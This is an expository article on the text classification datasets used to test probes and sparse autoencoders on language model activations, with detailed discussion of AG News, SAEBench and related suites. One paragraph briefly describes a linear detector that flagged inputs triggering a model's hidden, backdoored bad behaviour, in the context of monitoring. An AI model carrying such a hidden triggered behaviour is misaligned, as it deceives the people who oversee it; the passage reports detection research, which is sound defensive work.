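# Text classification datasets used to test probes of language model representations

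## Probes, labels and what a probe score can mean

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on the internal activations of a language model. It predicts a label attached to the text the model is processing, such as the topic of a news item, the sentiment of a film review or the occupation of a named person. Researchers usually take these labels from existing text classification datasets, which they combine into suites, fixed collections for scoring and comparing methods. If a probe predicts a label well on unseen texts, the activations carry information about that label. Whether the score shows anything more depends heavily on the dataset.

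The term "probe" comes from Alain and Bengio's *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016), which fitted linear classifiers to the layers of image-recognition networks, without changing the networks, and compared the classifiers to thermometers measuring temperature at many places at once. Language researchers had begun similar work slightly earlier. In 2015, Köhn and, separately, Gupta and colleagues trained classifiers on word vectors to predict grammatical and semantic properties. Belinkov's *Probing Classifiers* (2021) briefly reviews this history and the standard objections to the method.

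### From a news item to a probe

AG News sorts short news items into four topics, so we can ask whether an item about a football match is about sport. The model first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In an example from *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026), a common tokeniser splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness". Each token becomes a vector, or list of numbers, which a stack of layers then revises using the tokens before it. For example, the vector for "bat" may lose its animal features if "baseball" came earlier. The vector for one token at one layer is called an activation.

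The experimenter has to pick the layer and the token. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, ran 113 yes/no tasks, three of them made from AG News, through Google's Gemma-2-9B. They read the activation at the last token, where the model has processed the whole text, and chose layer 20 because ordinary probes did best there. Averaging the activations over all tokens instead helps when nobody knows which token carries the property, but an average over a French text cannot separate a response to French from a response to French nouns.

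Each news item is now a vector $h$ with a label $y$, which is 1 for sport and 0 for everything else. Logistic regression, the usual linear probe, turns the vector into a probability:

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-t}}$$

Here $w$ holds one weight for each number in the activation and $b$ is a constant. Training searches for the $w$ and $b$ that make the known labels most probable. It does this by minimising the sum of $-y\log p - (1-y)\log(1-p)$ over the training items, usually with a penalty on large weights. With more than two classes, a matrix $W$ replaces $w$ and the softmax function replaces $\sigma$.

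The penalty matters because a linear probe with more weights than training examples can usually fit any labels, even random ones. An activation in Gemma-2-9B has 3,584 numbers, and Kantamneni and colleagues trained on at most 1,024 texts per task. So they tried ten penalty strengths, kept the one that did best on a validation set, and then scored the probe on held-out test items.

### Accuracy, F1 and AUC

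Accuracy is the share of test items that the probe gets right. It overstates how good a probe is when one answer is much more common than the other. For example, if a dataset has four equally common topics and the one-versus-rest task is to separate sport from the other three, a classifier that always answers "not sport" is right 75% of the time.

F1 guards against this by looking only at how well the probe handles the positive class. It combines precision, the share of the probe's "sport" verdicts that are correct, with recall, the share of the real sports items that it finds:

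$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

$TP$, $FP$ and $FN$ count the true positives, false positives and false negatives. If 250 of 1,000 test items concern sport, and the probe finds 200 of them but also flags 100 items on other topics, its accuracy is 85%. Its precision is 0.67, its recall 0.80 and its F1 0.73. A classifier that always answers "no" has an accuracy of 75% and an F1 of zero.

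Both measures depend on a cut-off, normally $p = 0.5$, but AUC does not. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen positive item gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative item, so random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. However, AUC does not show where to put the cut-off, and when positives are rare, a probe can have a high AUC and a poor F1. Scores from studies that use different measures are not directly comparable.

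Belinkov asks whether a probe score of 87.8 is high or low. One baseline for comparison is the score from always guessing the most common class, and another is a probe's score on a network with random weights. Alain and Bengio put probes on an untrained network for recognising handwritten digits and found that its random layers alone cut the test error from 8% to 2%. Part of a probe's success can therefore come from the input and the probe rather than from anything the network learned.

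Another check is the control task, which Hewitt and Liang proposed in 2019. They gave words random labels, trained the same probe on those labels, and subtracted its accuracy from the accuracy on the real labels. A small difference suggests that the probe is memorising. Belinkov points out that this method suits labels on single words and that it is unclear how to extend it to whole sentences. This makes it hard to apply to topic and sentiment labels, which belong to whole texts. A more natural comparison for those labels is a text-only baseline, a classifier trained on the words without the model's activations.

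### Sparse autoencoders and sparse probing

A probe that weighs thousands of numbers at once gives little idea of how the model stores the property. Single neurons are often no clearer, because many of them respond to a jumble of unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that rewrites an activation as a combination of a few active units, called latents, from a large learned set. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, give the basic form, here with $h$ for the activation and $z$ for the latents:

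$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_E h + b_E), \qquad \hat{h} = W_D z + b_D, \qquad \text{loss} = \lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

ReLU sets negative values to zero. Training uses no labels. The first term of the loss penalizes reconstruction error, and the second pushes most latents to zero.

Sparse probing trains a probe on only $k$ neurons or latents, to test whether a few units carry a concept. Kantamneni and colleagues average each latent over the positive training texts and over the negative ones, keep the $k$ latents with the largest gap, and fit logistic regression to those. They use 16 or 128 latents, while Karvonen and colleagues focus on one. Even a latent that predicts a label very well may be partly a product of chance in training. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on the same model from different random starts.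 In five models, an average of 43.5 to 48 of the 50 latents whose removal did the most damage had no counterpart in another run. The cause was one direction that dominates the activations, and most of the top latents recurred once that direction was set aside.

### Decoded, represented, used

Someone might take a good score on the football task as evidence for three claims, each stronger than the last. The first is that a probe can decode the sport label from the activation. The second is that the model represents sport itself, rather than something that merely accompanies sport in these news items. The third is that the model uses that representation to produce its output.

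Given unseen test items and fair baselines, a labelled dataset can establish on its own only that a label can be decoded from a representation. This is a modest finding, because the topic was already in the text and no layer can add information about the input that the previous layer lacked. A linear probe detects whether the information is in a convenient format. Alain and Bengio compare a photograph of a lion with a printout of raw image data. The printout holds more information, but a person can readily recognise the lion only in the photograph. A probe's failure is harder to interpret than its success, since the information may be present in a form that a weighted sum cannot extract.

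Decoding is enough for some purposes, such as monitoring. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a linear detector that MacDiarmid and colleagues built for a model with a hidden, triggered bad behaviour. The detector distinguished triggered inputs from others with an AUC above 0.99. A detector used this way only has to flag the right inputs, but it has to do so on the texts it is applied to in deployment as well as on those in the test set.

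A probe score can't show that a model represents the named concept if another property agrees with that concept on every item in the dataset, because the score can't tell the two apart. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) describes an SAEBench test that deliberately pairs two attributes in its training texts, such as profession and gender, so that a probe can succeed by detecting either. Ordinary datasets can also pair properties by accident. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that separated ChatGPT's writing from human writing with an AUC of 0.82, but it fired mainly on full stops and other punctuation, and the machine-written texts in that dataset ended in a full stop more often.

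Well-chosen negative examples can rule out other explanations for a probe's score. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a probe for politicians. If the negatives are names of other people, the probe may be picking up anything political, including party names. If the negatives are random words, it may be picking up people in general. The paper also reports a neuron that identified the titles of scientific papers with an F1 above 0.95, yet titles accounted for less than half of its activations in running text. Most of the rest were section headings, which are so rare among random tokens that the negatives had hardly tested them. A high score is therefore evidence that a model represents a concept only relative to the alternatives that the negatives tested.

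Saying that a model uses a piece of information is a causal claim, and better negative examples do not help establish it. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only pairs whose main verbs were in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. A probe still recovered tense from one such network with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 82.9% for a network whose training data mixed the tenses. Much of the information came from pretrained word vectors, and probes scored far lower on networks that started from random vectors.

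To test use, an experimenter has to interfere with the activation and watch the output. In the simplest version one removes the part of the activation that lies along the probe's weights:

$$\tilde{h} = h - \frac{h \cdot w}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w$$

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, repeated this removal step on the language model BERT, training a new probe each time, until no linear probe could do better than always guessing the most common class. They then measured how often BERT still predicted the right word, which it had done about 94% of the time before any removal.

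| Property removed | Commonest-class guess (%) | Probe accuracy (%) | Word prediction after removal (%) | After removing as many random directions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a phrase | 59.3 | 85.1 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| Named-entity type | 86.1 | 93.5 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Part of speech, coarse | 31.8 | 92.3 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Part of speech, fine | 13.2 | 89.5 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Grammatical dependency | 11.4 | 76.0 | 7.1 | 12.3 |

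A probe can easily detect the start of a phrase, but removing that information does not hurt BERT's performance. Across the six properties in the study, probe accuracy and the harm from removal were almost unrelated, though six is a small sample. The last row, for dependency labels, is suspect because removing them took out 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions, and removing that many at random does nearly as much harm.

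*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) draws four conditions from this work: the property is present, removing it hurts performance, removing it hurts more than removing the same amount of random information, and putting it back restores performance. A null result is weaker evidence than a positive one because the model may keep a second copy of the information, as Barez and colleagues note, or may have finished using it at an earlier layer.

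Interventions can also show which parts of a probe matter to the model's answers. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) ranked SAE latents by how closely they align with a probe for true and false statements, and separately by how sensitive the model's True/False answer is to them. The two top-100 lists had 12 latents in common. Removing latents that ranked high on both lists changed 13 to 27% of the answers, compared with 6% for latents that ranked high only on alignment with the probe and 1% for random ones. The result comes from one probe in one model, under an instruction to answer falsely, but it shows that much of a working probe can rest on features with little influence on the answer.

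True/false statements come with an obvious model output to check, whereas news-topic datasets label the input without specifying what the model should do differently if the trace of that label disappeared from its representations. For most classification datasets, the dispute is therefore over whether decoding a label shows that the model represents it, and the answer depends heavily on the dataset's composition. Belinkov remarked in 2021 that hardly anyone had studied the effect of a probing dataset's size and composition. How does the source of the labels, such as a newspaper's sections, linguists' judgements of grammar or a database of famous people, affect what the same probe score can show?

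## The main dataset collections and how they were assembled

Today's suites consist largely of older datasets collected for other reasons. Researchers assembled the earliest suites to rank models that turn sentences into vectors, and later ones to test a model's knowledge of grammar or to compare sparse autoencoders. Each suite's purpose determined what its makers labelled and which wrong explanations of a good score they tried to rule out.

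### Suites for ranking sentence vectors

In 2018 Conneau and Kiela released SentEval, a kit for evaluating sentence encoders, which are models that turn a sentence into a single vector. Many of its 17 tasks are ordinary classification, such as deciding whether a sentence from a film review is positive, whether a customer liked a product, or whether the answer to a question is a person, a place or a number. The user leaves the encoder unchanged and trains logistic regression or a small neural network on its vectors. Probing uses the same procedure, but SentEval was meant to measure how useful the vectors were, without having to identify which property of the text made them useful.

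SentEval also includes ten tasks that Conneau and other colleagues designed to find out what information a sentence vector contains. For example, a classifier has to predict the tense of the main verb, whether the subject is singular or plural, or whether two neighbouring words have been swapped. Each task has 100,000 training sentences. In the tense task, verb forms from the training sentences don't appear in the test sentences, so a classifier can't succeed by memorising words.

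The classification part of Muennighoff and colleagues' Massive Text Embedding Benchmark (MTEB, 2022) originally had 12 datasets, including Amazon and IMDb reviews, tweets with emotion labels, toxic comments, requests to voice assistants, and Banking77, which contains customers' messages to a bank, divided into 77 types. A logistic regression classifier is again trained on the vectors, and the results appear on a public leaderboard. MTEB has no counterpart to the ten tasks described above. A company can use the results to choose which embedding model to buy for sorting its messages, but they give little information about which concepts the model represents.

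### Holmes and the labels of linguists

For *Holmes* (2024), Waldis, Perlitz and colleagues searched 28,000 papers from 2015 to August 2023 and selected 274 that probed language models for linguistic properties. Together these studies covered 289 tasks and 161 models. But only three models had been tested on more than a fifth of the tasks, and part-of-speech tagging was the only task used on more than a fifth of the models, so most scores had no others to compare with.

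Holmes contains 208 English datasets covering 66 phenomena in morphology, syntax, semantics, reasoning and discourse. In one part-of-speech example, the probe must classify "cucumber" as a noun from the word's vector. Other datasets cover negation, rhetorical structure or word complexity. Many of the labels come from established resources such as OntoNotes and the English Web Treebank, two collections of text with linguistic annotations, and BLiMP, a set of sentence pairs that test points of grammar. The division into categories is partly conventional. Holmes puts the tense of the main clause under semantics because Conneau and colleagues had done so, although a test for wrongly formed tenses would count as syntax.

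The probes in Holmes are linear and read the model's last layer. Waldis and colleagues trained each one five times from different random seeds and checked it against random labels, as in Hewitt and Liang's control tasks. For models of up to 200 million parameters, scores on the real labels averaged 0.31 higher than on the random ones, so these probes are mostly not just memorising. The datasets suit the study of concepts better than MTEB's do, since each one targets a single aspect of language and the labels are typically unambiguous. But the concepts are mainly linguistic, so testing whether a model represents sport or nationality requires other datasets.

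### Ten collections for finding neurons

Gurnee and colleagues built most of their data to find single neurons that respond to a concept. Their ten collections contain over 100 yes/no tasks and cover the language of speeches in the European Parliament, the programming language of source files, the origin of documents, parts of speech, grammatical dependencies, word forms such as tense, the spelling of tokens, mathematical typesetting in LaTeX, two-word phrases, and facts about named people. Apart from the three grammatical collections, all the texts come from the Pile, a large public dataset that was also used to train the models in the study.

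Almost none of these datasets required new hand labelling. The labels for a speech's language and a document's origin come from where the text sits in the Pile. Pattern-matching rules pick out capital letters, digits and subscripts. For source code, Gurnee and colleagues ran a program that identifies programming languages and kept the files it classified with over 90% confidence. A Python probe is therefore trained to reproduce another classifier's labels, and only on files where that classifier was confident. They also skipped the first 50 tokens of each file, because files often open with a licence in plain English. This helped little with HTML and XML, where plain text can appear anywhere, and probe accuracy was lowest on those two.

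The two-word phrases are the best example of negatives chosen to isolate a concept. Gurnee and colleagues took the thousand most common word pairs in the Pile's test split and dropped any pair in which one word predicted the other with a probability of 0.3 or more. They then hand-picked 21 of the remaining pairs whose meaning differs from that of the separate words, such as "social security" and "prime factors". For each phrase, they gathered 2,000 24-token snippets ending in the phrase, 4,000 ending in the first word followed by a different word, and 4,000 ending in the second word preceded by a different word. The probe reads the last token. For "social security", a probe that detected only "security" would find all 2,000 positives but also flag 4,000 negatives, so only a third of its positive predictions would be right.

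Some of the other collections have similar safeguards. The negatives for a verb tense are all verbs. For the numerator of a fraction, half of the negatives are denominators and half are random tokens. The spelling tasks are much weaker evidence about what a model computes, because properties such as whether a token contains a digit can be determined from the token alone. Gurnee and colleagues also warn that the speeches in their language task resemble one another in style and subject, so a probe might be detecting a feature of style or topic instead of the language.

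### From 61 tasks to SAEBench

Nobody has a list of the concepts a language model really uses, so researchers need some other standard for comparing sparse autoencoders. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, used 61 yes/no tasks with known labels. They reused the two-word phrases and many of the tasks about people, and added AG News topics, parliamentary languages, the grammar dataset CoLA, and several datasets on science questions, common sense and ethics. One of the simpler tasks is to distinguish base64, a way of writing binary data as letters and digits, from ordinary training text. They found the resulting measure quite noisy and thought that more and better tasks would improve it.

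SAEBench has fewer tasks but more uniform ones. Karvonen and colleagues made 35 yes/no tasks from five sources:

- Bias in Bios, a set of short biographies, for professions
- Amazon reviews, for product category and sentiment
- Europarl, the parliamentary speeches, for languages
- GitHub files, for programming languages
- AG News, for topics

In each task, the probe has to distinguish one class from the others, such as biographies of nurses from those of people in other professions. Each task has 4,000 training texts and 1,000 test texts, all truncated to 128 tokens. Tasks include at most five classes, so positives make up at least a fifth of the examples.

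The fixed sample size and short texts keep the amount of computation steady. Karvonen and colleagues wanted a full evaluation of one SAE to take no more than an hour or two. With these settings, sparse probing takes about three minutes per SAE on a single consumer graphics card, after a 15-minute set-up. But cutting texts short can remove the passage a label depends on, such as a complaint that appears only in the third paragraph of a review.

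Other researchers have copied the whole setup. *AbsTopK* (2025), which proposes a new type of SAE, uses 35 tasks of the same kinds, with the same sample sizes and 128-token limit. It also drops the first 150 characters of each GitHub file, as SAEBench does to avoid licence text, a precaution adapted from Gurnee and colleagues. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* uses the same form of test on different data. Its 92 yes/no tasks use activations from an artificial model whose features are known exactly. Each label records whether a feature, or a logical combination of two or three features, is active, so the labels cannot be wrong, but they do not describe any text.

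### Inside the 113 datasets

Kantamneni and colleagues aimed for variety in their collection of 113 datasets, all of them yes/no tasks. They had gathered the datasets for other purposes and later discarded some, so the identifying numbers run from 5 to 163 with gaps. The 113 come from 27 credited sources, and one source often supplies several of them.

The two main sources are Gurnee and colleagues' paper on neurons and Gurnee and Tegmark's *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023), a study of whether models encode where places are and when people lived or events happened. GLUE, a 2018 benchmark for ranking language-understanding systems, supplies another eight tasks. Seven are credited to SAEBench, with three from AG News, three from source code and one from Amazon reviews.

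| Family | Tasks | What the probe has to decide, for example |
|---|---|---|
| Places, people, artworks and headlines (Gurnee and Tegmark) | 23 | Is "INWOOD BASKETBALL COURTS" in Manhattan? |
| Two-word phrases (Gurnee and colleagues) | 21 | Does the text contain "living room"? |
| Questions, everyday reasoning and ethics | 18 | Is "asexual" the right answer to a question about binary fission? |
| News, medical texts and IT tickets by subject | 12 | Is this support ticket about hardware? |
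| People in Wikidata (Gurnee and colleagues) | 9 | Is this person a journalist? |
| GLUE | 8 | Is this sentence grammatical? |
| Spam, abuse, clickbait, fake news and machine-written text | 8 | Is this message spam? |
| Film reviews and emotions in tweets | 4 | Is "All moved in to our new apartment. So exciting" a happy tweet? |
| AG News | 3 | Is this news item about sport? |
| Source code | 3 | Is this file written in Python? |
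| Athletes | 3 | Is Jimmy Butler a basketball player? |
| Amazon reviews | 1 | Did the reviewer give five stars? |

Of the 113 tasks, 53 (47%) come from the two papers with Gurnee as first author. A plain average over the suite gives the 21 phrases nearly a fifth of the weight and AG News less than 3%. These weights result from the number of tasks each source yielded, not from a judgment about what matters in a language model.

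The tasks are also not all independent. Where a source has several classes, Kantamneni and colleagues usually made three tasks from it: three boroughs of New York, three American states, three countries, three diseases, three emotions. The labels of these tasks are related, since a place in Florida is never in Texas. Some concepts are also covered twice, from different sources. Two tasks ask whether somebody is a politician, one using Gurnee and Tegmark's historical figures and the other using Wikidata, and two are about a person's sex. News topics come from both AG News and a separate news collection.

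Turning these sources into yes/no questions sometimes changed what they were about. Gurnee and Tegmark built their lists to predict numbers such as latitude, longitude and dates. The 113 datasets replace the coordinates with boroughs and time zones, and the dates of headlines with whether Barack Obama was president at the time. One of the five tasks from a dataset on moral judgement is only to classify whether the text is short.

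Kantamneni and colleagues deliberately included tasks they expected to be hard. One task is to predict whether a headline, such as "Sebelius's Slow-Motion Resignation From the Cabinet", appeared on the front page. An editor's choice depends on what else happened that day, so the headline may not contain enough information to recover the label. A poor score on this task could therefore result from missing information as easily as from a weak probe. The prompts range from 5 to 1,024 tokens, and longer texts have their beginnings cut off. The test sets average 1,945 examples, though some have only about 100.

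### Why the same datasets keep coming back

| Suite | Size | Main material | Original purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| SentEval (2018) | 17 usefulness tasks, 10 probing tasks | Reviews, questions, sentence pairs | Rank sentence encoders |
| MTEB, classification part (2022) | 12 datasets | Reviews, tweets, customer requests | Rank embedding models |
| Gurnee and colleagues (2023) | Over 100 yes/no tasks in ten collections | The Pile, annotated grammar, Wikidata | Find neurons that respond to a concept |
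| Holmes (2024) | 208 datasets | Annotated corpora, earlier probing data | Compare models' knowledge of English |
| Gao and colleagues (2024) | 61 yes/no tasks | Gurnee and colleagues' tasks, AG News, question answering | Compare SAEs |
| SAEBench (2025) | 35 yes/no tasks | Biographies, reviews, speeches, code, news | Compare SAEs |
| Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) | 113 yes/no tasks | 27 sources, including most of the types above | Test whether SAEs improve probes |

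Much of this material is older than the suites that include it. Pang and Lee published a set of film-review sentences in 2005, which SentEval included in 2018 and Kantamneni and colleagues included among their 113 datasets in 2025. The film-review dataset SST-2 and the paraphrase dataset MRPC are in SentEval, GLUE and the 113. Gao and colleagues and Kantamneni and colleagues both include the two-word phrases from Gurnee and colleagues. Both list the phrases in the same order, which differs from the order in the original paper, so Kantamneni and colleagues probably took them from Gao and colleagues.

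Papers that use probing only as a side check tend to pick a few of the best-known datasets. *FaithfulSAE* (Cho, Oh and colleagues, 2025) trained SAEs on text that the language model itself had generated and tested them on SST-2, CoLA, AG News and Yelp Polarity, a set of positive and negative reviews. Delisle and Tan also used SST-2 and AG News, along with Amazon Polarity and Emotion, which are both in MTEB. In each paper, three of the four datasets concern either sentiment or news topics.

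The most obvious reason to reuse existing datasets is that their labels are free. Paying people to label thousands of texts is expensive, while a researcher with a new SAE can download AG News in a minute. At least 17 of the 113 tasks come from seven pages on Kaggle, a website where anyone can post a dataset. Researchers also reuse datasets for their size, because a probe trained on thousands of numbers per activation needs many examples, and the popular datasets have far more than most studies use.

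Researchers also reuse datasets to compare their results with earlier ones, but studies that share a dataset often differ in how much training data they use, which tokens they read and which metric they report. For AG News, Kantamneni and colleagues train on at most 1,024 items, read the last token and report AUC. Karvonen and colleagues train on 4,000 items per task, average over up to 128 tokens and report accuracy. Delisle and Tan use up to 2,000 items per topic, or 8,000 in all, and either average over at most 64 tokens or read the last one. Cho and colleagues allow up to 100,000 training items and average over every token. Readers can therefore compare methods within each study, but they can't compare AG News scores across these studies.

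Reusing existing datasets also limits which concepts researchers test. Karvonen and colleagues point out that labelled data covers only a small part of what a language model encodes, so their probing tasks examine a fraction of an SAE's latents. The suites include professions, languages and star ratings because people had already recorded those labels. An SAE might represent hundreds of other concepts well or badly with no effect on its score.

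A more serious problem is that most of these datasets were made to train or rank classifiers. If a spam filter can work by detecting phone numbers, the maker of its training data has no reason to add legitimate messages with phone numbers as a control. The two-word phrases and SentEval's tense task include such controls because their designers were already studying what representations contain. Topic and sentiment datasets, which supply most of the small recent test sets, generally lack them.

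## AG News and other topic labels

AG News appears in more of the recent suites than any other topic dataset. Its labels are easy to predict from vocabulary, so a high probe score on it needs careful interpretation.

### From a news database to four classes

The AG in AG News stands for Antonio Gulli, a computer scientist who worked on news search engines at the University of Pisa and compiled the original articles around 2004. According to Gulli's page, *AG corpus of news articles*, each database entry has fields for source, web address, title, short description, publication date and category.

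The version of AG News that probing studies use comes from *Character-level Convolutional Networks for Text Classification* (Zhang, Zhao and LeCun, 2015). The researchers built eight datasets because most public text classification datasets were too small to test neural networks that need a lot of training data. For AG News, they started with 496,835 categorised articles from more than 2,000 news sources and kept the four largest categories (World, Sports, Business and Sci/Tech). They took 30,000 training items and 1,900 test items from each category, for totals of 120,000 and 7,600. Each item contains an article's title and description, but not the article itself. The classes are the same size, so random guessing gives 25% accuracy.

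Zhang and colleagues used the existing AG News categories and do not say who assigned them. The labels probably record the section in which a news site ran the story. For Sogou News, a Chinese dataset in the same paper, they sorted web domains by hand into subjects such as sports and finance and gave every article the label of its domain, so nobody had to judge what an individual article was about.

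The layout of Gulli's database can also cause errors. An entry's unique key combines source, address and category, so one article can appear twice under two categories. Two newspapers that carry the same agency report also produce two entries. Zhang and colleagues mention no step for removing duplicates. If copies of a report ended up in both the training and test sets, a classifier could label the test copy correctly from memory, but if the copies had different labels, it would learn the wrong answer. The layout doesn't show whether or how often this happened.

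Research on label noise tends to treat existing labels as correct and add errors artificially. *Is BERT Robust to Label Noise?* (2022), which includes AG News among its datasets, describes a common recipe that changes a share $\varepsilon$ of the labels and spreads the changes evenly over the other $k-1$ classes:

$$p(\hat{y}=j \mid y=i) = \begin{cases} 1-\varepsilon & \text{if } j=i \\ \varepsilon/(k-1) & \text{if } j\neq i \end{cases}$$

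With $\varepsilon = 0.3$, a tenth of the Business items would be relabeled as Sports. Real mistakes in AG News are unlikely to look like that. An editor might file a story about a chip maker's profits under Sci/Tech, but hardly under Sports. The class names have also caused confusion. *Do Convolutional Networks need to be Deep for Text Classification?* (2017) lists Entertainment instead of Sci/Tech as one of the four.

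### What word counts achieve

The first item in the AG News training set has the headline "Wall St. Bears Claw Back Into the Black" and the label Business. "Wall St." makes the topic clear, even though "Bears" and "Claw" might suggest wildlife. A classifier that only counts words can learn to give "Wall St." more weight than the other two.

Zhang and colleagues counted how often each of the 50,000 most common training words occurred in an AG News item and fitted logistic regression to the counts, which gave 88.8% accuracy on the four classes. A second version used the 500,000 most common words and phrases of up to five words, and gave more weight to those that occur in few items. It reached 92.4%, or about 580 mistakes in 7,600 items. Their best neural network reached only 91.5%, and a recurrent network, which reads the words in order, reached 86.1%.

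Zhang, Zhao and LeCun (2015) found that phrase counts classified AG News more accurately than networks reading individual characters, and they attributed this largely to the dataset's size. Across their eight datasets, phrase counts remained competitive up to several hundred thousand examples, and the character-level networks did better only at several million. The result therefore doesn't prove that AG News contains nothing beyond vocabulary, but a probe that reaches 90% accuracy on its four topics does no better than phrase counts.

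Business and Sci/Tech are probably the hardest AG News classes to tell apart, because stories about technology companies can fit either one. Google's stock market flotation in 2004, for example, was news about both shares and a search engine. The label for such a story depends on which section a site happened to choose, so more knowledge of the subject wouldn't help a classifier much. Sports stories are easier to distinguish because they mention teams, scores and players' names.

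### Prompted models and probes

*Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification* (Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues, 2026) compares models' answers about AG News items with what probes can read from the models' activations. The study used three Llama models from 2023 and 2024, each in a base version and an instruction-tuned version, which has extra training in following requests. It also tested them on the film-review dataset SST-2 and on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions.

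Pecher and colleagues tested each model with ten "minimal" prompts, which do not explain the task, and ten "instruction" prompts, which name the task and the possible labels. They scored the answers in two ways. In the first, they compared the probabilities of the label words as the next token. In the second, they had the model generate up to 50 tokens and searched the text for a label, counting an answer as wrong if it contained no label or several.

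Prompt wording can greatly change a model's measured accuracy on AG News. With minimal prompts, the base version of Llama-3.1-8B wrote the right label for only 3.5% of items, far below chance. With instruction prompts, it reached 50.8%, and the instruction-tuned version reached 68.0%. Both versions reached about 89% when the minimal prompt included two labelled examples per class and the answer was chosen by comparing label probabilities.

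The probes were far less sensitive to the prompt. Pecher and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the activations of each layer. The classifiers for the middle layers did well on AG News and SST-2 whichever kind of prompt the model had read. For most of the models, accuracy peaked around layer 20 and then fell towards chance in the last layers. The researchers conclude that the models can do the task internally but go wrong when producing the output.

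The probes show only that the label can be decoded, and the model may never have sorted the items into the four classes. Still, the result is a good reason not to treat a low score from prompting as evidence that the model lacks the information.

Llama's 89% is lower than the score a classifier using phrase counts achieved in 2015. The comparison favours the phrase-count classifier because part of the task is learning how AG News assigns its labels, and that classifier was trained on 120,000 labelled items while Llama had eight. The language models tested are also small by current standards, so the figure doesn't show what AI can do now.

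The label probabilities also suggest that the base Llama-3.1 may have recognized technology stories but not expected the label "Sci/Tech". With instruction prompts, it gave Sci/Tech an average probability of 0.033, compared with 0.077 to 0.112 for the other three labels, although the classes are balanced. With minimal prompts and two examples per class, the average for Sci/Tech rose to 0.078, level with World.

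Leakage is another worry. Pecher and colleagues warn that instruction tuning may have included the datasets they test on, though they did not check. This would inflate a prompted model's accuracy. It would also change the meaning of a probe's result, because a model trained to sort AG News into its four classes may represent those classes only because of that training. The risk is lower for base models, but their pretraining data may still include the labelled items, which have been online for a decade.

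### A perfect score for the wrong reason

In the suite of 113 tasks, ordinary probes reached an AUC of 1.000 on two of the three AG News tasks. These scores are suspiciously high, given that the boundaries between some topics are unclear.

Another result from Kantamneni and colleagues explains this. They looked for the single sparse autoencoder latent that best solved each task, and the same latent was best for all three AG News tasks, with AUCs between 0.988 and 0.991. A latent gives each text a single number, so it can separate a topic from all the others only if that topic's texts have the highest or the lowest values. At most two topics can be separated this way, so the third score would be impossible if the negatives in each task were simply the other topics.

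The positives and negatives must therefore differ in something besides topic, probably length. The same latent scored 1.000 on a task that consists only of identifying short texts, and Kantamneni and colleagues classify its success on all four tasks as spurious, due to context length. It is unclear how the difference in length got into the AG News tasks. The problem is in this version of the tasks and may not affect other studies that use AG News. But the perfect scores here are almost no evidence of whether Gemma-2-9B represents sport or business.

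The results on a separate news collection in the same suite are more believable. Logistic regression on the last token reached an AUC of 0.978 for politics and 0.951 for entertainment.

### Easier and harder topics

Topic labels vary greatly in difficulty. In 2015, Zhang and colleagues ran the same methods on all their datasets, so their results can be used to compare the labels. The table gives the accuracies and includes Amazon star ratings as an example of a label that is not a topic.

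| Dataset | Classes | Guessing (%) | Word counts (%) | Best method in the paper (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DBpedia-14 | 14 | 7.1 | 96.6 | 98.7 |
| Sogou News | 5 | 20.0 | 92.9 | 97.2 |
| AG News | 4 | 25.0 | 88.8 | 92.4 |
| Yahoo Answers, by topic | 10 | 10.0 | 68.9 | 71.2 |
| Amazon reviews, by stars | 5 | 20.0 | 54.6 | 59.6 |

DBpedia-14 has the most classes and is the easiest to classify. It comes from DBpedia, a project that extracts structured facts from Wikipedia, and the task is to identify what kind of thing an article describes, such as a company, a village or a film. Zhang and colleagues picked 14 classes that do not overlap and took 40,000 training and 5,000 test articles from each. The text is the article's title and abstract, which usually begins by stating what the subject is, so a probe often only has to detect a word such as "village" or "film".

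Yahoo Answers has 1.4 million training questions, more than ten times as many items as AG News, yet no method tested exceeded 71.2% accuracy. More data doesn't solve the problem of overlapping topics. For example, a question about paying for college could reasonably go under education or money.

Probe scores on medical topics vary even more. In the suite of 113 datasets, Kantamneni and colleagues got an AUC of 1.000 for recognising texts on colon cancer but only 0.618 for texts on diseases of the digestive system. The best of eight other probing methods reached 0.686 on the second task. I doubt that Gemma-2-9B represents colon cancer but not digestive disease, so I suspect the labels or the choice of negative examples more than the model.

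Product category, one of the SAEBench tasks, should be among the easier labels to classify, since reviewers tend to mention what a product does. But Karvonen and colleagues report only averages over their 35 tasks, so their results don't show whether this is true.

### Business words or a business concept

Even on a sound version of AG News, a high probe score shows that subject matter is linearly readable from the activations, but not that the model has a dedicated representation of business. If the activations record which words appeared in the text, a linear probe can identify business articles by adding up positive weights for words like "shares", "profit" and "Nasdaq" and negative weights for words like "goal" and "coach", as a word-count classifier would. The probe could then score well even if the model had no direction that represents business itself.

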